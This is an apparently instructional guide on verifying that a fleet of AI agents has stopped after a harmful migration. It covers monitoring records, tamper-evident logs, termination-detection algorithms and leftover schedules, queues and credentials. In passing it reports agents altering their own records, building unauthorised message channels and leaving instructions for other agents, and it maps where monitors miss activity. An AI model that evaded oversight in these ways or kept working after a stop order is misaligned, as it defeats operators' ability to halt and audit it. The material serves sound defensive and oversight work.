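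When an agent adds a job to the system's scheduler, the scheduler later starts the job on the same server but in a different group. Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentLoupe* that a monitor limited to the agent's process tree will miss this job. Their tool labels each file that an agent writes and passes the label to any process that later opens or runs the file. In one test, it traced a scheduled job and the job's network connection to the model exchange that had created the job. They have not yet measured how often the tool misses a link or labels an unrelated process.

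### Status displays that were wrong

An agent dashboard can show the wrong status, so the company also needs these checks. The bug report *Completed Agent terminal tasks remain Running and leave uncancellable high-CPU log processes* describes such a case in Antigravity, Google's coding tool with built-in agents. Antigravity kept showing test commands as running after they had printed their final results, and the stop button had no visible effect. The Mac's activity monitor showed a different set of processes, all named "log", which took up nearly all the spare processor capacity until the user ended them by hand. The same thing happened with three AI models, so the fault was probably in Antigravity and not in a model. This is one user's account, and it doesn't establish how common the problem was.

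A display that shows finished work as running wastes time, but the opposite error could lead an operator to declare a stop too early. Apache fixed a bug of this kind in DUCC, software that shares work among many computers. DUCC's "agents" are ordinary programs, not AI. A full shutdown could finish while some agents and users' programs were still running. An agent could freeze while trying to send a report to a message server that had already shut down. Agents also ended users' programs one at a time, which made it more likely that the message server would shut down first. A company stopping its AI agents should therefore keep its monitoring and messaging systems running until it has checked every agent.

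An engineer who checks only processor use could easily mistake a working agent for a stopped one. In the 144 coding tasks that Zheng and colleagues measured, waiting for the model took up 40–45% of the total time. During these waits the server had little to do, and the harness held about 185 MB of memory.

### Who writes each record

In October 2026, NIST and two other US agencies advised organisations that train or test highly capable agents to monitor the model, the harness, the host computer and the network. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* adds that agents should have no access to the monitors or their logs. An executive at the security company Mitiga objected in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the agencies' list omits the accounts and tokens that agents act through. Other systems record how these accounts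 and tokens are used, so the agent does not write this evidence itself.

For the company, six kinds of record matter most:

| Record | Who writes it | Could an agent alter it? | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent transcript | The model and its harness | Yes, by what it outputs | Anything the model omits or never learned |
| Harness log | The harness | Often, if it can write to the same disk | Programs started inside a script |
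| Operating-system record | The server's kernel | Only with administrator rights | Other machines, and the reason for an action |
| Network flow record | Network equipment or the cloud provider | Not normally | Activity within one server, and the content of messages |
| Inference billing | The model provider | No | Programs that need no model, and models run elsewhere |
| Receiving service's log | For example, the payment processor | Not without administrator access there | Actions that never reach that service |

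A network flow record summarizes a connection by listing the two addresses, the time and the amount of data. It could show that server 14 connected to the payment processor at 5.20 p.m., but not whether it requested a refund. The provider's records may be useful even after the company has cut off inference. If the provider logs the requests it refuses, a refusal at 5.20 p.m. shows that some harness was still running and sending requests at that time.

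*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared an application's record of an agent with the kernel's. The agent ran a script that wrote a file and renamed it, and a separate program on the same computer then read the file. Langfuse, a tool that records the steps an agent's software reports to it, recorded nothing the separate program did. The kernel record traced the whole chain in all 120 runs and slowed the computer by 0.2% to 3.5%. Cui and colleagues designed the task to pass from the agent to a separate program, so the result shows that an application record can miss such activity but doesn't show how often. Their tool can't detect some faster ways of reading and writing files, and it loses its labels when the computer restarts.

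Combining records also helps an engineer understand what an agent was doing. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) captured both the agent's exchanges with the model and the resulting kernel activity, without changing the agent's code. The monitoring slowed three programming jobs by an average of 2.9%.

### Why an outside log is stronger evidence

Agents have altered some of their own records, but a log can be unreliable without any tampering. *Notarized Agents* (2026) observes that the code that misbehaves is often the same code that writes the record. Suppose a bug stops the harness from recording commands that time out. The transcript and the harness log will both omit those commands, and will agree only because the same program wrote both. The payment processor's log would still contain any refund that those commands requested.

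Many systems protect logs with a hash chain. Each entry includes a short code calculated from its contents and from the previous entry, so if someone later changes an entry, the codes no longer match. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) describes 500 attempts to tamper with such a log by changing, deleting, reordering or forging entries. Checking the codes detected every attempt. But anyone with the secret key used to calculate the codes could have written a new chain that passed the check.

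A chain protects only the entries that reach it, and *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) states that its system does not guarantee that every event is recorded. Removing entries from the end is also hard to detect, because the shorter chain is still valid. These are the entries the company needs after a stop order. Another organisation should hold a recent copy of the last code so that the company can tell if the chain has been shortened.

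*Hearsay* (2026) proposes keeping a second record outside the harness. A separate process logs every request the harness sends to the model and every reply, and a public service timestamps the latest entry. A program then compares the two records to find exchanges the harness omitted, which appear only in the outside record, and exchanges it invented or altered, which appear only in its own. The comparison needs to be automatic, because people who received the outside record were no better at answering questions about the run than people without it. Much of what they cited was the agent's own words, which proved only that the agent had output them.

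The outside record covers the model's side of an agent's work but not the agent's effects on other services. To record those effects, *Notarized Agents* proposes that each service sign a receipt for every request it receives and publish an encrypted copy that only the agent's owner can read. An agent could not forge these receipts without the service's key. But the method works only if a service's operator agrees to issue receipts, and the operator of the company's address checker may have no reason to.

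### Gaps, clocks and sampled traffic

Even a log that no agent can alter may have gaps. If a log records only activity, an empty hour could mean that nothing happened or that the logging program had crashed. The company can distinguish the two by having the program write a line every minute, even when nothing happens. If the lines stop at 5.10 p.m. and resume at 5.25, the company has no evidence for those 15 minutes. In their guidance, NIST and its partners ask operators to have a shutdown policy for monitor outages as well as for tampering, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

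If a server's clock is slow, activity after the stop can look like activity before it. If server 14's clock is two minutes slow, a merge that starts at 5.01 p.m. will appear in its log at 4.59. The engineer should compare each server's clock with a trusted one when the checks begin, and correct the times in the log. If nobody knows how far off a clock was, the company can't tell whether entries logged close to 5 p.m. happened before or after the stop.

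Network records may also be samples, because recording everything on a busy network is expensive. Suppose the equipment records one packet in 1,000, a packet being a small unit of data, and a refund request takes 20 packets. The chance that any part of the request appears in the record is

1 − 0.999^20 ≈ 0.02.

The record would miss a single refund 98% of the time, but it would have about an 86% chance of showing at least one packet from a run of 100 refunds. A sampled record can therefore reveal an agent still working at full speed, but it is poor evidence that the last agent has stopped.

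### Checking a sample of the 400 agents

A script can read the "populated" field for all 400 agents in seconds, so that check doesn't need to be limited to a sample. But an engineer might need ten minutes to go through one agent's open connections and compare its transcript with the outside logs. At that rate, 400 agents would take almost 67 hours.

Suppose 4 agents are still active and the company checks 211 at random, leaving 189 unchecked. The first active agent has a 189 in 400 chance of being among the unchecked ones. If it is, the second has a 188 in 399 chance, and so on. The probability of missing all four is

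(189 × 188 × 187 × 186) / (400 × 399 × 398 × 397) ≈ 0.049.

The company therefore has a 95% chance of finding at least one. With 210 checks, the chance would fall just short of 95%.

If only one agent is active, the company has to check 380 to have the same chance, because the agent must not be among the 20 left out:

1 − 20/400 = 0.95.

Checking the last 20 would take only about three more hours, so the company might as well check them all.

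Both figures hold only if the check always recognises an active agent. If it recognises one 90% of the time, 211 checks have about a 92% chance of finding at least one of the four. If only one agent is active, checking all 400 has a 90% chance of finding it.

The company must also choose the sample at random. If server 14 is out of contact, the engineer can check the 380 agents on the other 19 servers, but those 380 are not a random sample. The stop order may never have reached server 14, so the 20 unchecked agents are more likely than the rest to be active. Neither figure covers agents missing from the register, because the engineer can only sample agents listed in it.

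### Reporting what the checks covered

The company can conclude from a lack of recorded activity that the agents were inactive only if any activity would have been recorded. The OSCE monitors in Ukraine did not patrol at night, so they could conclude little from a lack of violations in their night-time notes. They also often could not tell who had fired a shell. The company has a similar problem if a refund appears under an account that 20 agents share with the customer service desk. One of the agents may still be active, or a member of staff may have approved the refund.

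*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sets out how to judge a claim about many actions when some records are missing. The operator first defines the claim, the period, the records needed and who writes each one. One confirmed exception contradicts the claim, even if other records are missing. To support the claim, the operator needs evidence that the records captured every relevant action, and each action must fit the claim. Otherwise the claim is undecidable, like the unsettled cases that Zhu and Wang allow for, and the auditor names the missing record. In an invented example from the paper, nobody can tell whether a person approved an email, because the firm lost an hour of its approval log while moving the log to new storage.

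At 6 p.m. the company's report might look like this:

| Check | What it covered | Result | What it did not cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control groups | 380 agents on 19 servers, at 5.40 p.m. | No live processes | 20 agents on server 14 |
| Model provider's log | All requests from the migration, 5–6 p.m. | 12 refused requests from server 14, the last at 5.52 | Models run elsewhere |
| Payment processor's log | All refunds from the migration's account, 5–6 p.m. | No new requests | Requests accepted before 5 p.m. |
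| Network flow record | One packet in 1,000 from all 20 servers, 5–6 p.m. | No traffic to the payment processor | Most short exchanges |

Three of the four checks found nothing, but the 12 refused requests show that at least one harness was still running at 5.52 p.m. The company therefore can't claim that all 400 agents have stopped, and it doesn't know which of the 20 agents on server 14 sent the requests. It can report that 380 agents had no live processes in their groups at 5.40 p.m. An engineer then has to go to server 14, or cut its power, and check for programs that its agents started on other machines.

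## Confirming that no task is still passing between agents

At 5.40 p.m. the engineer found no live processes for 380 of the company's 400 agents. That check can't find a task still in transit between agents, because the task is only a message on the network or in a queue and no process is working on it yet. When the message arrives, it may wake an idle agent or start a new program. Cutting off inference does not remove this risk, because the program may not need a model, and an agent that does need one could pick up the message after the company restores inference.

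Computer scientists call this problem distributed termination detection. Matocha and Camp compared 35 published solutions in *A taxonomy of distributed termination detection algorithms* (1998). Most treat each process as either active or idle. Only active processes can send messages. An active process can go idle at any time, but an idle process becomes active only when it receives a message. Under these rules, the work has ended if every process is idle and no message is in transit.

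Some agent systems already work much like this. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) describes agents with inboxes, in which a message can wake a sleeping agent. An agent that sends a message and sleeps until it gets a reply also wakes when the recipient goes to sleep. Anyone counting messages in that system would have to count this wake-up as a message.

### Asking each agent in turn

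Suppose three agents are finishing the records they were processing when the stop order came. Agent A cleans records, agent B resolves duplicates and agent C checks addresses. A coordinator, which is an ordinary program, polls each agent to find out whether it is idle.

- **5.30.00:** A replies that it is idle.
- **5.30.01:** C finds a bad address, sends the record back to A and goes idle. The network delays the message.
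- **5.30.02:** B replies that it is idle.
- **5.30.03:** C replies that it is idle.
- **5.30.04:** The coordinator declares a halt.
- **5.30.06:** The record reaches A, which starts work again.

All three replies were true, and all three agents were still idle when the coordinator declared the halt. Asking them again at 5.30.05 would have produced the same replies.

### Acknowledging a task only when everything it led to has finished

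In a method that Dijkstra and Scholten (1979), in *Termination detection for diffusing computations*, designed for work that starts from a single source, each process delays its final acknowledgement until everything it started has finished. For the company, the source would be the launcher that gives the agents their tasks:

1. When an idle agent receives a message, it records the sender as its activator.
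2. If it receives other messages while it is working, it can acknowledge those at any time.
3. It keeps count of the messages it has sent that nobody has acknowledged.
4. It acknowledges its activator last, after it has finished its work, acknowledged every other message and received an acknowledgement for everything it sent.
5. When the launcher has received an acknowledgement for every task it gave out, the work is over.

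Let *r* be the number of messages an agent has received but not acknowledged, and *s* the number it has sent that are still unacknowledged. The agent may send an acknowledgement only if

*r* > 1, or *r* = 1 and *s* = 0.

Suppose the launcher gave A its task, and A passed the record to C. While the record is on its way back to A, C has an unacknowledged message, so *s* = 1 for C. C therefore can't acknowledge A, so A can't acknowledge the launcher. The launcher still has a task outstanding and does not declare a halt.

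Dijkstra and Scholten proved that the method never declares a halt too early. The agents still involved form a tree, with the launcher at the root and each other agent linked to the one that activated it. An agent joins the tree only when it isn't waiting for any acknowledgements, so the links can't form a loop. It can't leave while it is waiting for one. If the launcher isn't waiting for any acknowledgements, the tree is empty, and no agent is working or has a message in transit.

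The method needs one acknowledgement for each message. Matocha and Camp cite a proof that, when delivery times are unpredictable, no method can do much better in the worst case. A bigger drawback for the company is that the agents must follow the method from the start of the migration. The method also suits an orderly finish better than a sudden stop, because if the company kills C before C acknowledges A, the launcher will wait forever. That is safer than declaring a halt too early, but the company still won't know whether the agents have stopped.

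### Counting the messages twice

The computer scientist Friedemann Mattern published a counting method in 1987. Each agent counts the messages it has sent and the messages it has received. The coordinator collects both counts from each agent once that agent is idle, adds them up across all agents, and repeats the round. It concludes that the agents have stopped only if the sent and received totals are equal and neither has changed since the previous round.

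One round would have caught the delayed record, because the coordinator would have found one message sent and none received. But one round can also falsely indicate that the work has ended. Suppose that all totals start at zero and that A reports first. Then C sends A a record. A wakes, sends a possible duplicate to B and an address to C, and goes idle again. B deals with the duplicate, goes idle and reports. C reports next, before the address reaches it.

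| Agent | Sent, round 1 | Received, round 1 | Sent, round 2 | Received, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The agents have sent three messages and received two, so one is still in transit. The first round shows only one sent and one received because the coordinator missed A's activity, as A had reported before it woke up. By the second round, the address has reached C and both totals have risen from 1 to 3. Because the totals changed, the coordinator has to run a third round. If that round also shows three sent and three received, the work has ended.

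A short argument shows why two matching rounds are enough. Let *R*₁ be the number of messages received according to the first round, and *S*₂ the number sent according to the second. Let *R* and *S* be the true totals at some moment between the two rounds. The totals never fall, and an agent can't receive a message before another has sent it, so

*R*₁ ≤ *R* ≤ *S* ≤ *S*₂.

If *R*₁ equals *S*₂, all four numbers are equal, and no message was in transit at that moment. No agent had received a message since its first report, so all were still idle.

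Safra's algorithm, a related method, passes a token from agent to agent and adds up each agent's count of messages sent minus messages received. An agent that has received a message since the token's last visit marks the token as unreliable, so the token has to go around again. In the example, the token would collect 0 from A, −1 from B and +1 from C, for a total of zero, but B's mark would keep the algorithm from wrongly declaring that all work had stopped.

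These methods are easy to get wrong. Fokkink, Karlos and Tatman (2026) found a subtle bug in an earlier version of their own algorithm by using a program that explores an algorithm's possible states, as they report in *A Fault-Tolerant Version of Safra’s Termination Detection Algorithm*. They also note that an earlier improvement to Safra's algorithm missed a case and could announce termination before all the work had finished. A company would be wise to use an established implementation instead of writing its own during an incident.

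### Taking a consistent snapshot

An inspector who visits two weapons depots on different days can miscount guns that are moved between the visits. If a party moves ten guns from the second depot to the first, they appear in neither count, and if it moves them the other way, they appear in both. Chandy and Lamport give a similar example in *Distributed Snapshots*, where two processes pass a single token back and forth. Recording the processes and the connections between them at different times can show two tokens or none.

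Their 1985 solution uses a special message called a marker to separate what happened before the record from what happened after it. With the three agents, it would work as follows:

1. A records its own state, which is idle, and sends a marker to B and C before it sends them anything else.
2. When B or C receives its first marker, it records its state and sends markers to the other two agents.
3. Each agent also records any message that reaches it after it has recorded its state but before it receives the sender's marker. These messages were in transit.
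4. The coordinator collects the records.

If C sent the bad address back to A before receiving a marker, C's own marker follows it along the same connection. A receives the address first and lists it as in transit. The snapshot then shows three idle agents and one message in transit, so the coordinator does not declare a halt.

The combined snapshot may show a state that never existed at any single moment. It is still useful for detecting a halt, because a halt is what Chandy and Lamport call a stable property, one that stays true once it becomes true. If the snapshot shows a halt, the work had ended by the time the snapshot was complete. If it shows activity, the work had not ended when the snapshot began, but may have ended since.

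The marker method relies on each connection delivering messages in the order they were sent, so that no message can overtake a marker. *Why Atomicity Matters to AI/ML Infrastructure* (2026) adds that the method fails if a component fails. Counting works even if messages arrive out of order, so it suits many queues better.

### Where AI agents break the assumptions

All three methods come with proofs, but the proofs hold only under conditions that the company's agents may not meet.

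| Assumption | How the migration could break it |
|---|---|
| The coordinator can account for every participant | A subagent is missing from the register |
| Every message can be counted | An agent leaves instructions in a shared file |
| Reports are accurate | A faulty harness reports the wrong totals |
| No machine crashes | Server 14 stops answering |
| Only a message can wake an idle agent | A timer starts the 2 a.m. job |

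If an agent is missing from the register, the totals can match while a message is still in transit. Suppose the registered agents have sent one another 1,200 messages, of which 1,199 have arrived and one is stuck in a queue. One of them has also received a message from an unregistered subagent. The registered agents will report 1,200 sent and 1,200 received, and further rounds will give the same totals for as long as the message stays in the queue.

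Zhu and Wang avoid this problem by giving every message its own identifier and matching each one separately. The subagent's message would then have a receipt but no recorded sender, and the stuck message would have no receipt. Software that resends a message has to keep the same identifier, or the repeat will look like a new task. This matters for agents because resuming a paused run repeated actions from before the pause in two of the six frameworks Khan tested.

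Shared files are harder to check than messages. A message has one sender and usually one recipient, but several agents may read the same file, or none may read it until next week. Comparing the number of writes with the number of reads would therefore not show whether an instruction is still waiting. Email has the same problem, and it can also involve people. If an agent has emailed an employee asking them to merge a customer's records, the employee may do it after the agent has stopped.

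Agents may also use a channel nobody meant them to have. OpenAI's agents made their first unauthorised message board out of a shared software repository, and according to Zhan and colleagues, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board that replaced it. Counting messages only in the approved channels would have missed all of these exchanges.

An agent's "idle" status can be unreliable. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) surveyed how 17 agent frameworks determine whether a run should continue. In the agent software kits from OpenAI and Anthropic, a run normally ends when the model replies without requesting any tools. An idle status may therefore mean only that the model has stopped requesting actions, even if a program it started earlier is about to send a message.

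None of the 35 solutions in Matocha and Camp's survey could handle processes that send false reports. Researchers have shown that a group can agree on a single value if more than two-thirds of its members are reliable, but the company can't assume that many are reliable when all 400 agents share a model. Even a reliable majority might not help, because the sender and recipient may be the only ones who know about a private message.

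### A silent machine and a slow one look the same

Suppose the coordinator has heard nothing from server 14 since 5.52 p.m. The server may have crashed, or it may be working normally on a network that is delaying its messages. By 6.30 the coordinator has received the same messages in both cases, so any rule that relies only on messages must give the same answer in both. If the coordinator declares a halt, it is wrong when the server is still working. If it keeps waiting, it may wait forever for a server that has crashed. Waiting until 7.30 doesn't solve this problem, because the delay could be longer still.

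If every reply were guaranteed to arrive within 30 seconds, the company could tell a crashed machine from a slow one, because a longer silence would mean a crash. Fokkink and colleagues explain that detecting the end of work despite crashes requires a perfect failure detector, which never mistakes a live machine for a crashed one and eventually notices every crash. Engineers can build one if they know the maximum network delay, but ordinary networks don't guarantee a maximum. The company therefore needs something other than messages, such as an expired lease or an engineer who has switched off the power.

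Once the company knows that server 14 is off, it still has to deal with messages the server sent earlier. In the algorithm by Fokkink and colleagues, the other machines discard their counts of messages exchanged with a crashed machine and ignore anything from it that arrives later. The company could do the same by blocking messages from server 14. The algorithm is also designed for machines that never come back after a crash, so the company has to make sure the server does not restart and resume its old tasks.

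### Recent work on AI agents

Researchers have done little to apply these methods to AI agents. Much of the work that mentions termination addresses a different question. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025), for example, studies when a group of agents has settled on an answer firmly enough to end the discussion. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (2026) presents a language for planning how agents exchange messages and guarantees that they won't all get stuck waiting for one another. It leaves the problem of model calls that never return for future work.

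*Safe to Resume?* (2026) comes closer. It builds on Chandy and Lamport's model to study checkpoints, the saved states from which an agent can restart. The paper doesn't treat messages in transit as a separate part of a checkpoint, although a framework may save pending work with the state of a process. So the company should not treat a set of saved agent states as proof that nothing is in transit.

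Zhu and Wang draw on all three classic methods. They require every message sent before the stop to have exactly one recorded outcome:

- The recipient accepted it, in which case somebody must also account for the task it created.
- A barrier refused it.
- It expired under a deadline that the system enforces.

In Zhu and Wang's scripted tests, the verdict was that work had not stopped if a message was still in transit. If a service gave no usable evidence, the verdict was unsettled. They also prove that this second case has no general solution, because no outside observer can always give a definite and correct answer about a service that can neither list all its pending work nor refuse late actions.

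### Closing the channels and emptying the queues

The company can avoid many of these problems by making its agents communicate through a message broker, a program that stores messages and passes them on. The broker can keep the counts, so the company doesn't need to rely on the agents' totals. In the system built by Zhan and colleagues, agents never hold the broker's credentials. A separate program on each machine checks every task, records it and places it in the queue as a single operation, so a task can't enter the queue without a record. This guarantee covers only messages that go through that program.

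The company should close other shared channels before it starts counting. If it counted at 5.30 p.m. and closed a shared folder at 5.40, an agent could use the folder to pass on a task in between. The company should remove the agents' access to the folder completely and keep a copy for its engineers, because an agent with read-only access could still read an instruction that another had left earlier. It should also suspend the agents' mailboxes and block incoming replies from outside services that could start new work.

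Next, the company should tell the broker to accept no new messages from the migration and deliver none of those it already holds. The broker should confirm that it has done so, because the instruction is itself a message and may arrive late. In tests by Zhan and colleagues, some control commands took about 2.3 seconds to take effect on the busiest machine.

Deleting the waiting messages without blocking new ones would achieve little if agents were still active. Zhan and colleagues ran workflows in which one agent produced faulty output, and examined the harmful actions that could still be prevented when an alert came. Only 1 of these 76 actions had already been issued, so there was almost nothing in the queue to cancel. Agents that had not yet run would have produced the other 75.

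With the broker closed, the company has to decide what to do with the messages in the queue. Draining the queue means letting the agents finish the remaining tasks. That can be sensible when a half-finished job would cause more trouble than a finished one, but here it would merge the records of more customers who share a name. Deleting the messages would prevent this, but staff would lose the list of records that still needed attention. It is probably best to move the messages to a holding queue that no program reads, and delete them after staff have checked the list.

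An empty queue is weak evidence if the company looks only at messages waiting for delivery. Many brokers keep a message until the recipient confirms that it has finished the task, and put it back in the queue if the recipient disconnects first. Suppose 220 messages are waiting and each of the 400 agents is working on one more. If all the agents disconnect, the number waiting rises to

220 + 400 = 620.

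If the company had killed the agents without closing the broker, the next program to connect could have started on those 620 tasks.

The broker would now show no tasks in progress. But 20 of the 400 agents were on server 14, and if that server lost its connection but kept running, they may still be working on their copies of 20 tasks that the broker has put back in the queue. The company can put all 620 messages in the holding queue, but it has to keep those 20 tasks marked as unsettled until someone reaches the server.

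## Finding work left to run later, and deciding how long to watch

By 6.45 p.m. the company has moved its 620 messages to a holding queue and found no live processes on 19 of its 20 servers. The nightly jobs are still due to start at 2 a.m., and neither step would reveal them. Zhu and Wang list other things that can preserve an agent's authority after the agent has ended, including timers, reservations at outside services and records of requests to retry.

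### Shutting down related work in order

Lu sets out an order for shutting down everything an agent has started. The design is for AI evaluations, in which researchers test a model's abilities and behaviour, but the steps suit the migration too:

1. Use protected records of the agents' work to find every task they started, delegated or scheduled, and the permissions each task uses.
2. Cancel the tasks that are running or waiting.
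3. Disable schedules, along with any saved instructions or changed settings that could restart the work.
4. Revoke access.
5. Have an independent verifier check for anything that could continue or restart.

The company may have to go through the list more than once. If at step 3 it finds a saved instruction that another agent has already followed, it has to go back and cancel whatever that agent started.

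Leaving revocation until step 4 helps because some services let only the account that created a task cancel it. A company that revoked the account first might need the service's staff to cancel the task. Revocation might not stop the task anyway. As Zhu and Wang point out, a service may check a token when it accepts a task but not again when the task takes effect.

But cancelling tasks takes time, and agents that are merging records or paying refunds can do more damage in the meantime. So the company was right to cut off inference and block new tokens at 5 p.m., even if some tasks are now harder to cancel. The exception is a task that the cut-off itself would start, which needs to be cancelled first.

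### Tasks that start when an agent falls silent

If a program is set to start a task when an agent's regular signal ends, Lu recommends disabling that task before stopping the agent, because stopping the agent ends the signal.

Much ordinary software works this way. One example is Temporal, a workflow engine, which saves the progress of a long job so that the job can continue after a crash. Temporal's guide *Long-Running Activity* describes how programs called workers carry out the tasks and send the engine a regular signal, or heartbeat. It recommends heartbeats for database migrations, among other uses.

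Suppose one of the company's agents has started a Temporal job to copy 10,000 records. The worker running the job sends a heartbeat every 30 seconds with the number of the last record it copied, and Temporal allows 90 seconds without one. If the company kills the worker at 5 p.m., Temporal will treat the missing heartbeats as a crash and give the task to another worker by 5:02. The new worker will continue from the last saved record.

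The company should cancel the task in the engine first. The worker receives the cancellation only when it sends its next heartbeat, so a worker with a five-minute interval could keep copying records for another five minutes. Freezing the worker is no better than killing it, because a frozen worker sends no heartbeats either.

Someone can also create such a trigger to cause damage. The US Justice Department's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network Sentenced* describes a software developer who wrote code to lock out every user if his employer disabled his account. The code ran on 9 September 2019, when the employer put him on leave and revoked his access, and it affected thousands of users around the world.

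An operator can't spend hours looking for triggers while its agents are still doing damage. Its register should have a field for anything that will start if an agent goes silent, so that the operator can disable it within seconds. If a service has to keep running, Lu would have a trusted replacement take over before the agent stops. Because there may be triggers nobody has found, the operator can first block refunds and changes to records at the services that carry them out, so that a task that starts when the agents go silent would fail.

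### Schedulers and workflow engines

The company needs to know which record to check in each place where work can be left to run later, and what that record looks like once the work can no longer run.

| Where work can remain | Record to inspect | Sign that the work is disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system schedulers | Cron files and timers on Linux, Task Scheduler on Windows, launch files on a Mac | No active entry, and no new process at the next due time |
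| Cloud schedules | The provider's record of each schedule | A state of "disabled" |
| Workflow engines | The list of schedules and the list of open runs | Every migration schedule paused, and no open runs |
| Queued jobs | Counts of delayed, waiting and in-progress messages | All three at zero for several minutes, with senders blocked |
| Webhooks | The list of webhooks in each outside service's settings | No registration, and a test event that starts nothing |
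| Build pipelines | The workflow page of each code repository | Workflow disabled, and no run in progress |
| Saved instructions and shared memory | Notes, summaries, search indexes and agent settings | Files in quarantine, and a test agent that can't retrieve them |
| New accounts or keys | The log of accounts, keys and permissions created since the migration began | No entry on any access list, and a refused test request |
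| Tasks given to people or other firms | Sent email, support tickets and orders | Written confirmation of the cancellation |

The usual scheduler on Linux, cron, can also start a program whenever the computer boots, according to *Scheduled Task/Job* (2019), part of the US non-profit MITRE's catalogue of attackers' methods. If the engineer cuts the power to server 14 and switches it on again a month later, such a job will run at once. The engineer should therefore read the server's disk from another machine before restarting it.

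MITRE's *Cross-Platform Behavioral Detection of Scheduled Task/Job Abuse* (2025) covers other systems. Windows, for example, can log security event 4698 when someone creates a scheduled task. MITRE also recommends checking containers (isolated environments for running programs) for scripts that wait in a loop without using a scheduler. Its checks look for unusual authors and times, but a migration agent's job may look ordinary, so the company should also check every job created or changed during the migration against the register.

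Some agent platforms have their own scheduler, which a search of the company's servers would miss. Cloudflare's *Schedule tasks* describes one that stores tasks in a database table, keeps them when the agent restarts, and wakes the agent when a task is due. An agent's start-up code can safely create its recurring tasks every time it runs, because the platform ignores exact duplicates. But if the company deletes a task created this way and leaves the code in place, the task will return the next time the agent starts.

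Amazon's cloud business, AWS, records whether each schedule is enabled or disabled. The record also includes the schedule's time zone, according to AWS's *GetSchedule*. A job set for 2 a.m. in New York will usually start at 7 a.m. in London, so an engineer in London who sees nothing run at 2 a.m. local time can't tell whether the job has been stopped.

In Temporal, an engineer can list schedules, pause them and preview their future start times. According to Temporal, deleting a schedule does not affect runs it has already started. Switching off the engine may only postpone the work, because a schedule can have a catch-up period in which the engine starts runs it missed while unavailable.

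The list of schedules may also be incomplete. Tenzer, in *Temporal Schedules*, recommends using a schedule for a calendar time such as 3 p.m. on Wednesdays, but a timer inside a run for a relative delay such as "wait 2 days", so the company also has to check the open runs. Ending an agent by hand may not end its run. Diagrid, which sells workflow software, cautions in a short answer titled *How do I safely terminate a misbehaving production AI agent?* that manual termination does not override the safeguards that preserve work in progress.

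### Queues, webhooks and build pipelines

The company has already closed its own message broker, but its agents may also have used queues at a cloud provider. To confirm that an AWS queue is empty, AWS advises blocking all senders and then checking how many messages are delayed, being processed by a program, or waiting for delivery. All three counts should stay at zero for several minutes, because they are approximate.

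An unfinished message can also return to the queue when a time limit runs out. The default limit is 30 seconds, according to AWS's *Amazon SQS visibility timeout*, but users can change it. If the company has set it to two hours and an agent took a message at 4.59 p.m., another program could pick up the same message at 6.59.

A webhook is a web address that an outside service contacts when something happens. Suppose the address checker contacts one whenever it finishes a batch, and a program on the company's server then updates the customer records. The instruction to contact the server is in the address checker's settings, so searching the server won't find it. The company has to delete the webhook in those settings, and should also have its own server refuse the messages in case the address checker has already queued some.

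A build pipeline tests and releases software automatically, either at set times or when somebody changes the code. An engineer can disable one on GitHub, a service for storing code, from the repository's "Actions" page. GitHub's *Disable and enable workflows* says that GitHub disables scheduled workflows in public repositories after 60 days without activity, but the company's code is probably in a private repository, and 60 days is far too long to wait anyway. The engineer should also look for code changes that the agents have proposed but nobody has approved, because the pipeline may run them if a colleague approves them later.

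### Saved instructions and shared memory

An agent may have left text that another agent will later treat as an instruction, and checking the schedulers would not reveal it. For example, one of the migration agents might have left a note in a shared file saying that records with the same name belong to the same customer. If the company starts a new agent next month to prepare invoices, that agent could read the note and begin merging records again.

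Deleting the note may not be enough, because another agent may have copied it into a summary, or a search tool may have stored it in an index. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that change over time, recommends tracing unsafe material into everything derived from it, including summaries, indexes, workflow rules, saved skills, permissions and stored plans. Experiments have shown that planted memories can persist and take effect later, but the survey acknowledges that these experiments do not prove that an operator needs to roll back all the derived material.

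The survey advises quarantining the material before deleting it. Investigators will need the note to learn why the agents merged the records and which other files came from it. After that, an engineer can start a test agent with no access to real records and ask it how to handle two customers with the same name. If the agent repeats the rule, a copy may remain somewhere. A correct answer is weaker evidence that no copy remains, because the agent may not have retrieved it that time.

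### New accounts, and tasks given to other people

Some agents may have created keys or accounts that aren't in the register. The opinion piece in TechRadar also highlights OAuth grants, which let one service act on a user's behalf in another without the user's password. A grant may remain after the company changes the user's password, so an engineer has to check the list of connected applications for it.

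*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) warns that a revoked agent identity can keep its registration and its trust relationships with other systems. It recommends removing the identity from every access list and closing down or reassigning whatever the agent owned. If the refund service still listed migration-212 as a trusted agent, somebody who restored migration-212's account by mistake would also restore its power to pay refunds.

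In IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent*, Guy Bourgault of the technology company Concentrix seems to give the opposite advice. He suggests deactivating an agent without removing it completely, so that staff can bring it back quickly. That makes sense for routinely retiring a useful agent. After a harmful migration, the company should archive the agents' instructions and settings but remove the agents' access.

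Employees who received emailed requests from the agents will not know about the stop unless somebody tells them. The company should search the agents' sent messages and tickets, contact each recipient and ask for a reply. If a recipient doesn't answer, the task remains unsettled.

Stopping work given to another firm may depend on a contract. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes contracts that let a company withdraw an agent's legal authority, along with every credential the agent passed to its subagents. The two firms would agree on notice periods in advance, and the document withdrawing the authority would settle the legal status of anything the agent attempted afterwards. This could prevent a dispute over a purchase order the supplier received at 5.10 p.m. The company would still need to phone the supplier to stop the delivery.

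### Rebuilding a server instead of searching it

A search can miss things, and the risk grows with the number of servers. Suppose each of the company's 20 servers has a one in five chance of holding one unregistered job, and a careful search finds nine out of ten such jobs. After the search, each server has a 2% chance of still holding one. If the servers are independent, the probability that at least one job remains is

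1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 0.33.

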